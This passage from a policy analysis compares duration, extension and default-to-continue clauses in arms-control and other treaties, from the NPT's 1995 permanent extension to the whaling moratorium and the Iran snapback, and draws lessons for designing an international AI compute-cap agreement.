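But a right to a second extension probably would not have saved the treaty. Both governments had to agree to extend, and Trump was unlikely to sign a binding extension when he had already passed up an easier arrangement. Putin's offer required no Senate vote or inspections, lasted only a year, and left the United States free to back out.

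Russia and the United States also had disputes that no duration clause could have settled, and their relationship had broken down well before the term ended. Russia stopped carrying out important parts of the treaty with almost three years left. Two days before expiry, Ryabkov said that talks on nuclear stability would require far-reaching changes in American policy toward Russia as a whole. Washington wanted limits that covered China, which refused to take part.

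A clause that kept New START's limits in force until one side gave notice might have made a difference, because Trump would have had to withdraw rather than let the treaty expire. He might have withdrawn anyway, since he considered the treaty badly negotiated. Yet neither country used its right to withdraw in the 15 years the treaty was in force. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation instead of withdrawing, and said it would respect the limits.

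Such a clause would probably have preserved the numerical limits without the inspections. Those limits would still have had some value for nuclear weapons, because American satellites and other intelligence could monitor Russian forces from a distance. A compute cap without inspections would be worth much less, because a satellite can find a large data center but cannot show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a model above the limit.

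## A first term, then a majority vote on permanence

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had an initial term of 25 years and, unlike New START, no limit on the length of an extension. Its members had agreed to meet when that term ended and decide by majority vote how long to extend the treaty, and in 1995 they made it permanent. It is the only major arms control treaty to have moved from a fixed term to unlimited duration through a procedure in its own text.

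The NPT entered into force in March 1970 and sets different duties for two groups of states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, may keep them for the time being. They promise not to transfer the weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament under Article VI. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Making the treaty permanent would therefore bar most members from ever acquiring nuclear weapons without setting the five nuclear powers a deadline to disarm.

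### The 25-year compromise

The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Geneva talks that produced the treaty, and both wanted it to last indefinitely. Italy and Switzerland led the opposition. In the United Nations record of the talks, the Italian delegate, Caracciolo, objects that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity." He said that few treaties had survived even one generation, and that a promise of permanence might therefore weaken this one.

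Italy also had a practical reason to object, as did West Germany. Bunn (1994), a lawyer who worked on the treaty for the US government, explains that both countries relied on their alliance with the United States instead of having their own nuclear weapons, and that the alliance was not permanent. The North Atlantic Treaty allowed members to leave after 20 years, starting in 1969. Italy could therefore have lost American protection while still being permanently bound not to build nuclear weapons.

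Switzerland was more concerned about disarmament. In a memorandum of November 1967, it warned that countries without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely unless the nuclear powers were moving toward giving up their own weapons (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, *A subtle call to greatness*, 2025).

Italy tried several ways of softening the commitment. One version, from July 1967, would have treated states that raised no objection after a review conference as confirming their membership. A confidential paper written in Washington that month (National Security Archive, 1967) instead called for states to join on the understanding that only a threat to their supreme interests could excuse them from their obligations. A state that wanted other changes could propose amendments.

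Italy also proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving, so any government could have left at the end of a term without giving a reason. According to Bunn, the American and Soviet drafters borrowed the idea of successive terms but rejected the easy exit. They left the decision at the end of the term to the members as a group. An individual state could still leave at any time, but only under a supreme interests clause, with three months' notice and an explanation to the UN Security Council.

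The negotiators agreed on an initial period of 25 years. This preserved the possibility of a permanent treaty for the superpowers and gave the other members a date on which to judge whether the nuclear powers had met their commitments.

### The options in Article X.2

The resulting clause, Article X.2, required the parties to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force (United Nations 1995, plenary record). The conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" or would be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods."

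The conference could not vote to end the treaty, but members who wanted it to end could have sought a very short extension. Bunn reports that some non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, suggested extending it for perhaps two years and voting again in 1997. They hoped to force the nuclear powers to agree on a nuclear test ban in the meantime.

Bunn thought this plan dangerous because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference. A second might have been illegal, in which case the treaty could have ended in 1997 whatever its members wanted. Governments unsure whether the treaty would survive might also have started preparing to build weapons. Venezuela's proposal for a 25-year extension followed by another conference met the same legal objection.

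The plural "periods" offered a possible way around the problem. Two periods of 25 years with nothing between them would be the same as one period of 50, so Bunn reasoned that the drafters must have meant something more. Drawing on the Italian proposal, he read the plural as allowing the 1995 conference to approve an endless series of 25-year periods, each starting automatically unless a later conference voted to stop. The later conference would not need any power to extend the treaty, because the members would already have extended it in 1995.

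South Africa identified a different version, a series of periods in which the members would have to vote in favor of each new one. Nigeria had raised the legal question at the UN General Assembly, which asked the parties for their interpretations. South Africa responded with the opinion now published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994), and its diplomats presented their analysis in January 1995. Du Preez (2026) recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that other delegations mistook this option for South Africa's own position. Du Preez, a South African delegate, had recommended it to the foreign minister, with periods of 15 years, but the minister never approved the recommendation.

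| Option | What would happen later | Who put it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited duration | No further decision on duration | The United States, Russia and their allies |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends with the period | Nigeria |
| Successive periods with automatic renewal | A majority can stop the next period | Bunn, Indonesia |
| Successive periods with a vote for each | A majority must approve the next period | South Africa's legal analysis |

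The last two options would have different results if a conference deadlocked. The treaty would stay in force under automatic renewal, but it would end if each period needed a new vote. The options otherwise look almost the same, and supporters could describe either as extending the treaty forever.

Governments also disagreed about what would happen if the 1995 conference could not decide. Some developing countries said that the treaty would expire. Graham, an American arms control lawyer who later led the US campaign for extension, argued in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) that it would stay in force until the parties agreed otherwise. Each side could point to the wording. Article X.2 contained no expiry date and no option to end the treaty, but it would have been odd to provide for extending a treaty that was going to continue anyway.

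This dispute affected how hard each side could bargain. If the treaty would expire in a deadlock, countries without nuclear weapons could withhold their votes until the nuclear powers made concessions. They would gain little by holding out if it would continue anyway, and Craig and colleagues think the American position discouraged resistance for this reason. The parties never had to settle the question, because the conference reached a decision. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the same argument by stating what happens if no option wins a majority.

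### The search for 90 votes

The NPT had 178 parties by the time the conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, so any option needed 90 votes. Because the clause required a majority of all parties, not just of those voting, an absence had the same effect as a no vote. This worried the American government, because only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference. At that attendance, an extension would have needed 71 of the 84 votes, or about 85 percent. Onderco and Nuti (2020) report in *Extending the NPT*, an oral history of the conference, that barely half the parties came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994.

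American officials had already persuaded the other members to move the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomatic missions. They also encouraged countries outside the treaty to join and vote. Several small Pacific states did so, and the US Department of Energy paid to fly a representative of Palau to the conference. In the end, 175 of the 178 parties took part.

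The United States, Russia, Britain and France had made indefinite extension without conditions a major aim of their foreign policy, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Vice President Al Gore formally led the American effort, and Graham visited dozens of capitals. President Bill Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and Mexico. Shortly before the conference, the US secretary of state publicly recalled that an American aid package had saved Mexico's economy from collapse.

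Much of this effort aimed to keep the Non-Aligned Movement from taking a common position. The movement's members made up more than half of the treaty's parties, and Graham later wrote that no option could have won against their coordinated opposition. The Canadian ambassador, Christopher Westdal, described a strategy of finding non-aligned countries that might support permanence and isolating the critics.

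The nuclear powers also made some concessions before the conference began. The United States had come to support a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, the main demand of the non-aligned countries at earlier review conferences, and had stopped insisting on a right to leave such a ban after ten years. On 11 April, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting countries without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack, but it did not include the binding guarantees that many of them wanted.

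The two sides accepted an Indonesian plan to vote on all the proposals at the same time and, if none won a majority, to drop the least popular and vote again. But they never agreed on whether the ballot should be secret. The non-aligned countries wanted a secret ballot to protect their members from pressure, while the Western countries and Russia wanted each vote to be public. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) describes how this argument continued through most of the conference. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, was the conference's president.

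### South Africa's proposal

South Africa was the first country to build nuclear weapons and then give them up, and it joined the treaty only in 1991. In February 1995, Clinton and Colin Powell, the recently retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to ask President Nelson Mandela to support indefinite extension. Mandela's office referred the letters to Deputy President Thabo Mbeki, who met ministers and officials in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April.

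Du Preez, who attended the meeting, remembers the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, favoring a limited extension, and Nzo's adviser favoring a single fixed period. Mbeki overruled both. He considered the treaty too important to risk and compared freedom from nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. To address the concerns of countries that wanted disarmament, he proposed pairing permanent extension with principles that would carry moral weight but would not be conditions for the treaty's survival. Du Preez and another diplomat, Peter Goosen, worked overnight on the principles and on ideas for stronger reviews of the treaty.

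Nzo presented the plan to the conference on 19 April. He said South Africa supported indefinite extension in principle and opposed both conditions and a fixed period because either might end the treaty. The principles would serve as a "yardstick" for judging what members had done. Dhanapala asked the South Africans to turn their proposals into draft documents.

Accounts differ on why South Africa took this position. The Acronym Institute says that South Africa gave up on the rolling option after failing to unite other non-aligned countries around it, and under pressure from the United States and its allies. Du Preez says he has seen no evidence that American pressure influenced Mbeki. Du Preez took part in the decision and has reason to defend it, but his account draws on his own notes and internal memoranda. It also shows that the American letters had some effect, since they led to the meeting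 where Mbeki made the decision.

The change divided the non-aligned countries. Their ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, and many wanted to endorse rolling 25-year periods. South Africa and Benin argued for permanence, and the meeting ended without a common position. Selezneva (2025) credits South Africa and Canada with mediating between the nuclear powers and the countries that had first opposed indefinite extension.

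### Three drafts

In the conference's opening debate, 116 countries spoke. The Acronym Institute counted 35 that called for indefinite and unconditional extension and another 44 that favored indefinite extension without mentioning conditions. Seven Arab states would support indefinite extension if all countries joined the treaty, a demand they aimed mainly at Israel. Even with those seven, the total was 86, four short of a majority. But many delegations had not spoken, and Dhanapala concluded from private conversations with them that there was a majority for permanence. He also found that most wanted more progress on disarmament.

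By the deadline of 5 May, the conference had three proposals before it:

- Canada's draft would make the treaty permanent without conditions. Dhanapala and Rydell give it 104 co-sponsors, including many non-aligned countries.
- Mexico's draft would also make it permanent, but it came with calls for a test ban, an end to the production of nuclear weapons and a stronger review process.
- A draft from eleven non-aligned countries led by Indonesia would extend the treaty for rolling periods of 25 years, with a conference at the end of each period that could vote to stop.

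Canada had coordinated its resolution to show that permanence had enough support to win, and the signatures exceeded the required majority by 14. Du Preez doubts that this support would have held in an actual vote, because many non-aligned delegates privately told the South Africans that they had signed without instructions from their governments. A survey by two advocacy groups found only 63 to 73 countries in favor of unconditional permanence.

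Fifteen defections would have left Canada's draft without a majority in the first round, and the outcome would then have depended on where those votes went. Dhanapala and Rydell note that Mexico's draft appealed to many of Canada's co-sponsors, and a switch to that draft would still have produced a permanent treaty. Du Preez believes that most non-aligned delegations preferred some form of rolling extension. If so, permanence could have lost, especially in a secret ballot.

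### The package and the decision without a vote

Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote even if permanence was sure to win, because members that lost might have less confidence in the treaty, and its rules depended on their cooperation. A year earlier, Bunn had warned that the losers of a narrow vote "might go home mad and even withdraw." Dhanapala had preferred automatic 25-year renewals, because the chance of a negative vote would have given the nuclear powers a reason to disarm. Once he saw that most members favored permanence, he looked for another way to keep some of that pressure.

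Dhanapala negotiated with a group of 25 delegations that included the nuclear powers, the main regional groups and critics such as Indonesia, Iran and Mexico. Most of the treaty's members had no direct part in drafting. On 8 May, he told the full conference that none of the three proposals had consensus and asked for 48 hours. He then presented his own package of three decisions.

Decision 1 strengthened the treaty's review process. Members would still hold a review conference every five years, but they would now use the preparatory meetings to discuss substance as well as procedure. At each conference, they would consider both past performance and future steps.

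Decision 2 set out principles and objectives developed from the South African draft. According to Kimball and Rydell's *The NPT in 1995* (2020), these included finishing talks on a test ban by September 1996, negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals.

Decision 3 made the treaty permanent. Dhanapala regarded it as legally binding and the other two decisions as politically binding, so a nuclear power that ignored the disarmament objectives would face criticism but would not put the treaty's duration in question. The documents referred to one another, at the suggestion of Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, so that members could treat them as a single bargain.

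The wording of Decision 3 let opponents accept it without endorsing permanence. An early draft had the conference decide "by consensus" that a majority favored indefinite extension. Some governments accepted that the majority existed but did not want to appear to belong to it, so Dhanapala removed the phrase. The final text provided that, "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty would continue indefinitely. Nobody had to count votes, so the argument over secret ballots no longer mattered.

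A dispute over Israel almost upset this arrangement. On 9 May, fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution that criticized Israel's nuclear facilities and called on it to join the treaty. Egypt had pressed the issue for more than a year and, according to Onderco and Nuti, now threatened to call a vote. They judge that the United States would have won a permanent extension either way, but Egypt had leverage because everyone else wanted to avoid a vote.

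The members could not agree on naming Israel, so Dhanapala delayed the decision for another day. The revised resolution instead called on all Middle Eastern countries outside the treaty to join it, and supported a zone there free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. When the Arab states would not sponsor the weaker text, the United States, Russia and Britain did. After a last change at Iran's request, the conference adopted the three decisions and then the resolution without a vote on 11 May. It could not agree on a final declaration reviewing the treaty's past five years.

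### Persuasion or pressure

Many accounts describe the outcome as a compromise in which the nuclear powers gained a permanent treaty and the other members gained new ways to hold them to their promises. Westdal called it "permanence with accountability." Dhanapala is convinced that the members extended the treaty without a vote only because the package included commitments on disarmament and the Middle East.

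Craig and colleagues reject this account. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union together failed to get a permanent treaty in 1968, but the United States succeeded in 1995, and they attribute the difference to the end of the Cold War. Non-aligned countries could no longer resist one superpower by moving closer to the other, and many needed American trade, aid or goodwill. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, complained that countries used to play in the stadium of the Cold War and were now "playing in Yankee Stadium." Venezuela's ambassador left the conference early in protest when his government dropped its opposition to permanence.

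They also consider the package a way for the losers to save face. It gave members no way to enforce the disarmament objectives, and by accepting permanence they gave up the threat of voting against another extension. The Middle East resolution mainly concerned a country outside the treaty.

Their evidence of pressure is strong, and even Westdal acknowledged that powerful countries had used it, though he denied that it explained the result. But not every government that changed its mind did so under pressure. Italy told the conference that the world had changed since the 1960s and the main danger was now the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries and possibly to terrorists. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 had made that danger clear. Many countries also valued the treaty because, as Bunn argues, it offered some assurance that their rivals would not build a bomb.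 Craig and colleagues interpret Italy's shift as another effect of American dominance, but this makes their theory hard to test, since they count both reluctant and willing supporters as evidence for it.

Onderco and Nuti found that Western governments spent their preparations gathering votes and barely discussed what they might offer in return. They had collected much of their support before the package existed, so the package cannot explain most of the majority. Pressure, shared interests and the concessions on nuclear testing explain it better. The package does help explain why countries that preferred a different outcome let the decision pass without forcing a vote, though they also had little to gain from a vote they expected to lose.

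### Binding the minority

A majority could make the treaty permanent for everyone because each member had accepted Article X.2 when it joined. Indonesia and the other supporters of rolling periods did not have to consent again in 1995, whereas an amendment would normally not have bound the states that rejected it. The US Senate had approved the clause with the rest of the treaty in 1969 and did not vote again in 1995. A country that objected to the result could still withdraw, but only North Korea has since announced a withdrawal.

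The procedure also meant that the members didn't have to make the decision again. Du Preez points out that with 25-year periods, they would have faced their next choice at the review conference held in 2022, which failed to reach consensus on a final document. He thinks they might have been unable to agree on another extension. This is a serious problem for South Africa's version, in which each period needed a positive vote, but not for automatic renewal, under which the treaty would have continued despite the deadlock.

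Legislators might be more reluctant to accept such a clause in an AI agreement. In 1969, the vote on the NPT's future was about 25 years away. If a compute cap had a first term of five years, senators would know that the temporary limit they were approving might soon become permanent, and that other countries' votes could decide whether it did.

The balance of interests would also be different. The strongest supporters of a permanent NPT were countries that it allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. A compute cap would restrict the United States and China most, and a majority of the other members could vote to extend it over their objections. Both would probably insist on a veto over any extension, which would remove much of the advantage of majority voting.

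Finke's plan for a five-year cap shares part of this design, because the parties would decide later how the agreement continues, possibly without unanimity. But the cap could end if they failed to agree, whereas every option in Article X.2 kept the NPT in force for at least a further period.

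## Continuing by default until someone objects

Under a default-to-continue clause, a treaty continues unless someone acts to stop it, so governments that want to keep its limits don't have to win support for renewing them. A government that wants the limits to end has to say so, usually in a written notice that every other party will read.

Continuing by default matters because governments often fail to agree on renewal for reasons that have little to do with the treaty. Suppose the United States and China sign a five-year compute cap. When the five years are up, the American president is undecided and the two countries are quarreling over trade. A fixed-term cap would lapse, even if neither government particularly wanted it to, whereas one that continued by default would stay in force until one of them was unhappy enough to end it publicly.

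The clause also gives a temporary agreement a simple way to become permanent. A hesitant government can accept a short first term because it knows it can leave afterward. If the cap proves tolerable, it continues because nobody ends it. In the United States, the Senate would approve the clause along with the rest of the treaty, so continuing would not require a second vote.

Drafters have set the default in several ways:

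| Agreement | If nobody acts | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | It continues indefinitely after 1936 | Two years' notice from any party |
| US-Japan Security Treaty (1960) | It continues indefinitely after 1970 | One year's notice from either party |
| China-Russia friendship treaty (2001) | It renews every five years after the first 20 | Notice from either party a year before a term ends |
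| Whaling moratorium (1982) | Commercial catch limits stay at zero | Three quarters of the votes cast |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Once a participant complains, UN sanctions return | A Security Council vote to keep sanctions relief |

### A minimum term followed by notice

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a race to build battleships after the First World War. Under the official British text (FCDO, 1924), the United States, the British Empire and Japan could keep only the capital ships named in the treaty and had to dispose of the rest, including ships under construction. The treaty limited the capital ships in their future fleets to 525,000 tons each for the Americans and the British, and 315,000 tons for Japan. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller figure because the Americans would also have to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The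 Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice at least two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. A notice would end it "as regards all the Contracting Powers," and the parties would have to meet in conference within a year. As Finke points out, the government giving notice didn't need a reason.

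Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The treaty therefore ended on the earliest possible date, and its open-ended phase never began. Time reported that the whole world had long expected the move. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio since 1922, and the Japanese government now wanted equality with the Americans and the British.

The notice period did give the other governments a chance to save some of the limits. In a statement reproduced by ibiblio, the American government stressed that the limits still had two years to run and offered to negotiate. A conference opened in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out the next month. The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker treaty that restricted the size of individual ships but not of total fleets. They also went back to a fixed term. Under the text held by the National Library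 of New Zealand, the new treaty would end on 31 December 1942, and consultations on a successor would start in late 1940. By late 1940, Britain had been at war for more than a year and France had signed an armistice with Germany.

Japan used the two-year notice period, from 1934 to 1936, to work on designs for the Yamato class, battleships far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Builders laid the first keel in November 1937. An AI developer could likewise use a notice period to design systems that exceed an agreement's limits.

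Finke nevertheless counts the Washington treaty as a relative success, and it did hold down battleship building for well over a decade. It was less successful with cruisers because it limited their size but not how many a navy could have. Navies competed in building cruisers instead, and the parties had to negotiate another treaty in 1930 to close this gap. Automatic continuation would have preserved the gap along with the limits.

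The 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan has a very similar clause, though its history is very different. According to a copy released by the CIA, Article X keeps the treaty in force until both governments think the United Nations can adequately protect peace in the area around Japan. After ten years, however, "either Party may give notice to the other Party of its intention to terminate," and the treaty ends a year after the notice.

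Either government could first give notice to end the treaty in June 1970. Neither did, despite strong opposition to the treaty within Japan, and the alliance is now in its 67th year. Japan gets American protection, and the United States gets military bases in Asia. Because of the clause, the two governments never had to renegotiate the treaty to keep it going, though the clause did not create those interests.

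The security treaty shows how long an arrangement that continues by default can last when both sides benefit from it. The naval treaty is more like a compute cap because it made governments give up something they wanted to build. One of those governments ended the treaty as soon as it could.

### Renewal for repeated periods

Article 25 of the 2001 *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* between China and Russia sets a first term of 20 years (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2001). Unless either side gives written notice a year before the treaty expires, it "shall automatically be extended for another five years," and the same rule applies to each later term.

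A party can therefore end the treaty only at five-year intervals, whereas the Washington and US-Japan clauses let a party give notice at any time after the minimum period. This gives governments certainty for longer, but opponents again have a date to organize around.

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have twice announced an extension of the treaty. They officially decided on the first in June 2021 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping Holds a Video Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin*, 2021), and Putin said the new term would begin in February 2022 (The Moscow Times, 2021). They agreed on another extension under Article 25 in May 2026 (Xinhua, *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2026). That term starts in February 2027, according to the China Leadership Monitor.

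Both announcements came after the deadline for objecting, when the treaty was already set to renew automatically. A government that wanted to end the treaty in February 2022 had to give notice by February 2021, four months before the first announcement. The deadline for the current term passed in February 2026, three months before the second announcement.

New START expired that same February. Russia was a party to both treaties, and doing nothing ended one and prolonged the other.

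The clause deserves little credit for this. The China-Russia treaty requires little of either country that it does not already want to do. The two countries promise, among other things, not to use force against each other, not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to aim strategic missiles at each other. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, described the visit at which the leaders announced the latest extension as largely routine. Chatham House's *China and Russia's strategic duo endures* (2026) attributes the strength of the relationship to shared interests, not treaty obligations. The treaty has not yet come up for renewal at a time when either side regretted signing it.

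### The whaling moratorium

The default protecting the international ban on commercial whaling is much stronger. The ban has lasted 40 years, although its text called for a review within the first few.

The ban rests on a convention of 1946, which set up the International Whaling Commission and gave each member country one vote. The rules on seasons, species and catch limits are in an annex called the Schedule. By ratifying the convention, governments also accepted a procedure for changing the Schedule:

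1. Three quarters of the members voting must approve the change. This threshold is in Article III of the convention, which the Dutch government publishes as Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst, Washington, 02-12-1946* (1946).
2. The Commission notifies all the member governments, and the change takes effect after 90 days if none of them objects.
3. If a government objects in time, the others get at least another 90 days to decide whether to object too.
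4. The change then binds every member that has not objected.

No legislature has to ratify the new rule. The International Whaling Commission's Schedule (2010), for example, lists amendments due to take effect on 13 October 2010, 90 days after notification, unless there were objections.

The Commission used this procedure in 1982 to set catch limits for all commercial whaling at zero. Twenty-five countries voted in favor, seven voted against and five abstained. Abstentions did not count, so the proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes and passed with one to spare. Several of its supporters, including Kenya and Costa Rica, had no whaling industry.

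The California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010) quotes the text of the whaling ban, which set catch limits at zero for the 1986 coastal season and the 1985/86 season at sea "and thereafter." The International Whaling Commission also promised to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice," to complete a comprehensive assessment by 1990 at the latest, and then to consider setting other limits.

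Because the text included the words "and thereafter", opponents have needed three quarters of the votes to lift the ban, and a little over a quarter is enough to keep it indefinitely. If the text had covered only a few seasons, supporters would have needed three quarters of the votes to renew the ban. The promised review obliged the Commission to study the question, but not to change anything.

The scientists largely did what the text required. By the early 1990s, they had developed a cautious formula for calculating how many whales a population could safely lose, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. But by then, some governments opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were. The members would not apply the formula until they agreed on an inspection system, and they never agreed on one.

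A scientific review of a compute cap could end the same way. Experts might conclude that researchers had solved alignment, while a blocking minority kept the cap to protect jobs or hold back a commercial rival. Governments that would accept a cap only until AI was safe would need a rule that raised the cap once that condition was met, rather than a promise to consider raising it.

### Japan's objection and exit

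Governments accepted this procedure in 1946 because a member that was outvoted could still object to a new rule and refuse to be bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium in time. Norway never withdrew its objection, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993 without leaving the Commission or breaking its rules.

Japan gave up its exemption by withdrawing its objection in stages in the late 1980s, after the United States threatened to cut Japanese access to fishing in American waters. From then on, it needed the Commission's permission. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium* reports that the Commission refused Japan's 1989 request to let whalers in four coastal villages kill 320 whales. Japan continued killing whales under an exception for scientific research. When the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its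 Antarctic program did not qualify, Japan started a smaller program.

In September 2018, Japan proposed allowing commercial catches from abundant populations and making the Schedule easier to change. The proposal got 27 votes in favour and 41 against, well short of the 51 needed for a three-quarters majority. In December, Japan gave notice that it would leave. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting the next day.

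This is good evidence that a member strongly opposed to a limit will eventually leave if nobody can lift it. Iceland had already left for the same reason in 1992. It rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium.

Japan's withdrawal did little damage to whale conservation, though. Japan had stayed for more than three decades, and the moratorium continued to bind the remaining members that had not opted out. After leaving, Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and restricted its whalers to its own waters. A withdrawal would do more damage to an AI agreement. Japanese whaling gives other countries no reason to start whaling, but a very large training run in China would immediately put pressure on the United States to match it. An opt-out like Norway's would be almost as damaging if either country used it.

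### The Iran snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a default to bring sanctions back. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto any new resolution to do so.

Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the deal, kept permanent members from vetoing the return of sanctions by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. As Mishra (2025) explains in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance." Within 30 days, the Council's president had to call a vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If it failed, the old sanctions returned automatically, so any permanent member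 could bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

The right to restore sanctions was due to expire with the resolution's provisions in October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. They gave notice on 28 August and later judged that Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer.

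On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, five short of the number required. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to postpone the deadline by six months also received only four votes, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

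The default worked only partly as its designers intended. Russia declared that "there has been no snapback" and refused to accept the result. Iran moved to suspend a new agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Council had also revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but nobody ever approved the candidates for it. In September 2026, the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

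The sanctions remain in force without the experts who were supposed to monitor them, because the sanctions returned when the Council did not vote to stop them, while the panel needed the Council's approval. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if its cap continued by default but its inspectors needed a new mandate or budget every year.

A snapback could be useful after the parties have relaxed a compute cap. Suppose they had raised the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP after encouraging safety research, and one party then reported a serious danger. The cap would return to 10²⁴ after 30 days unless the United States and China both voted to keep the higher figure. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, by contrast, an emergency cut to the cap lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

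The trigger would need careful drafting. A country behind in AI could report a danger merely to slow the leader. The parties might also disagree about who was entitled to use the trigger. In 2020, the United States tried to restore the Iran sanctions two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Security Council refused to recognize its right to do so.

### Easy exits and blocked exits

The usual objection to clauses that continue a treaty by default is that one unhappy major party can still end most of the treaties that contain them. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all five naval powers without having to give a reason. A compute cap with the same clause would last only as long as the less committed of the two leading countries wanted to keep it.

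But a fixed term makes the same weakness worse. If an extension requires both governments to agree, either can end the treaty by doing nothing, then blame the expiry date or the other government. Under a default clause, a government that wants to leave has to give notice and remain bound by the limits while other governments try to change its mind. This gives the treaty real protection against delay, indifference and political deadlock, but very little against a government that has firmly decided to leave.

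Drafters can adjust this protection through the notice period. The Washington treaty's two-year notice period left time for a conference. Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long. If an outside country suddenly bought enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. But four months is very little time for diplomacy, and a new American administration could give notice in January and be free of the cap by the end of May.

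Inaction also affects a compute cap differently from most limits. A ban on whaling means the same thing every year, but a fixed compute cap allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. To hold capabilities steady, the cap would have to fall by default. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year unless the parties voted to keep it where it was. Companies would find a falling cap much harder to accept than a fixed one.

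Requiring a large majority to end or loosen the limits would stop one unhappy party from ending them alone, but it would recreate the problem the whaling commission had with Japan. Governments would anticipate this, and an American senator could ask why a review clause in an AI agreement should mean any more than the one adopted with the whaling moratorium in 1982. One answer would be to make the limits easier to lift over time, as the Antarctic mining ban does after 2048. Relaxing a compute cap could require three quarters of the votes during its first ten years and a simple majority after that, which would give a dissatisfied member some reason to wait rather than withdraw.

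## Whether a limited term makes agreement easier

Supporters of a temporary AI agreement assume that governments would sign it more readily than a permanent one. Political scientists give two main reasons why they might: governments may bargain less stubbornly over a short deal because they have less to win or lose, and an end date protects them if the deal turns out to favor another country. Statistical studies lend some support to both ideas, although few of the treaties studied resemble a limit on a technology with military uses.

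### Bargaining over a long future

According to the standard theory of international cooperation in the 1980s, governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have more reason to keep their promises, because cheating now would lose them years of cooperation. Scholars call this expectation the shadow of the future. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted the argument but pointed out that governments must first agree on what to promise. They bargain harder at that stage when they expect a long future together, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

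Fearon's model has two stages:

1. Two states choose between two possible deals. Both would take either deal over none, but they have different favorites. Each holds out for its own, bearing the cost of having no agreement, until one gives in.
2. The states carry out the deal. Either could gain for a while by cheating, but once the other notices, cooperation ends for good.

In talks on AI, the United States might want compute allowances based on the chips each country already has, while China might want equal allowances. Both might prefer either system to a race, but each might still spend years waiting for the other to concede.

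If the states think they can enforce either deal and do not settle at once, the average delay before they agree is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the yearly values to the first state of the deal it prefers and of the other deal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The states are bargaining over the difference between x and y. The yearly losses from having no agreement are c₁ for the first state and c₂ for the second. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a government values a benefit next year than the same benefit today, so a low rate means a long shadow of the future.

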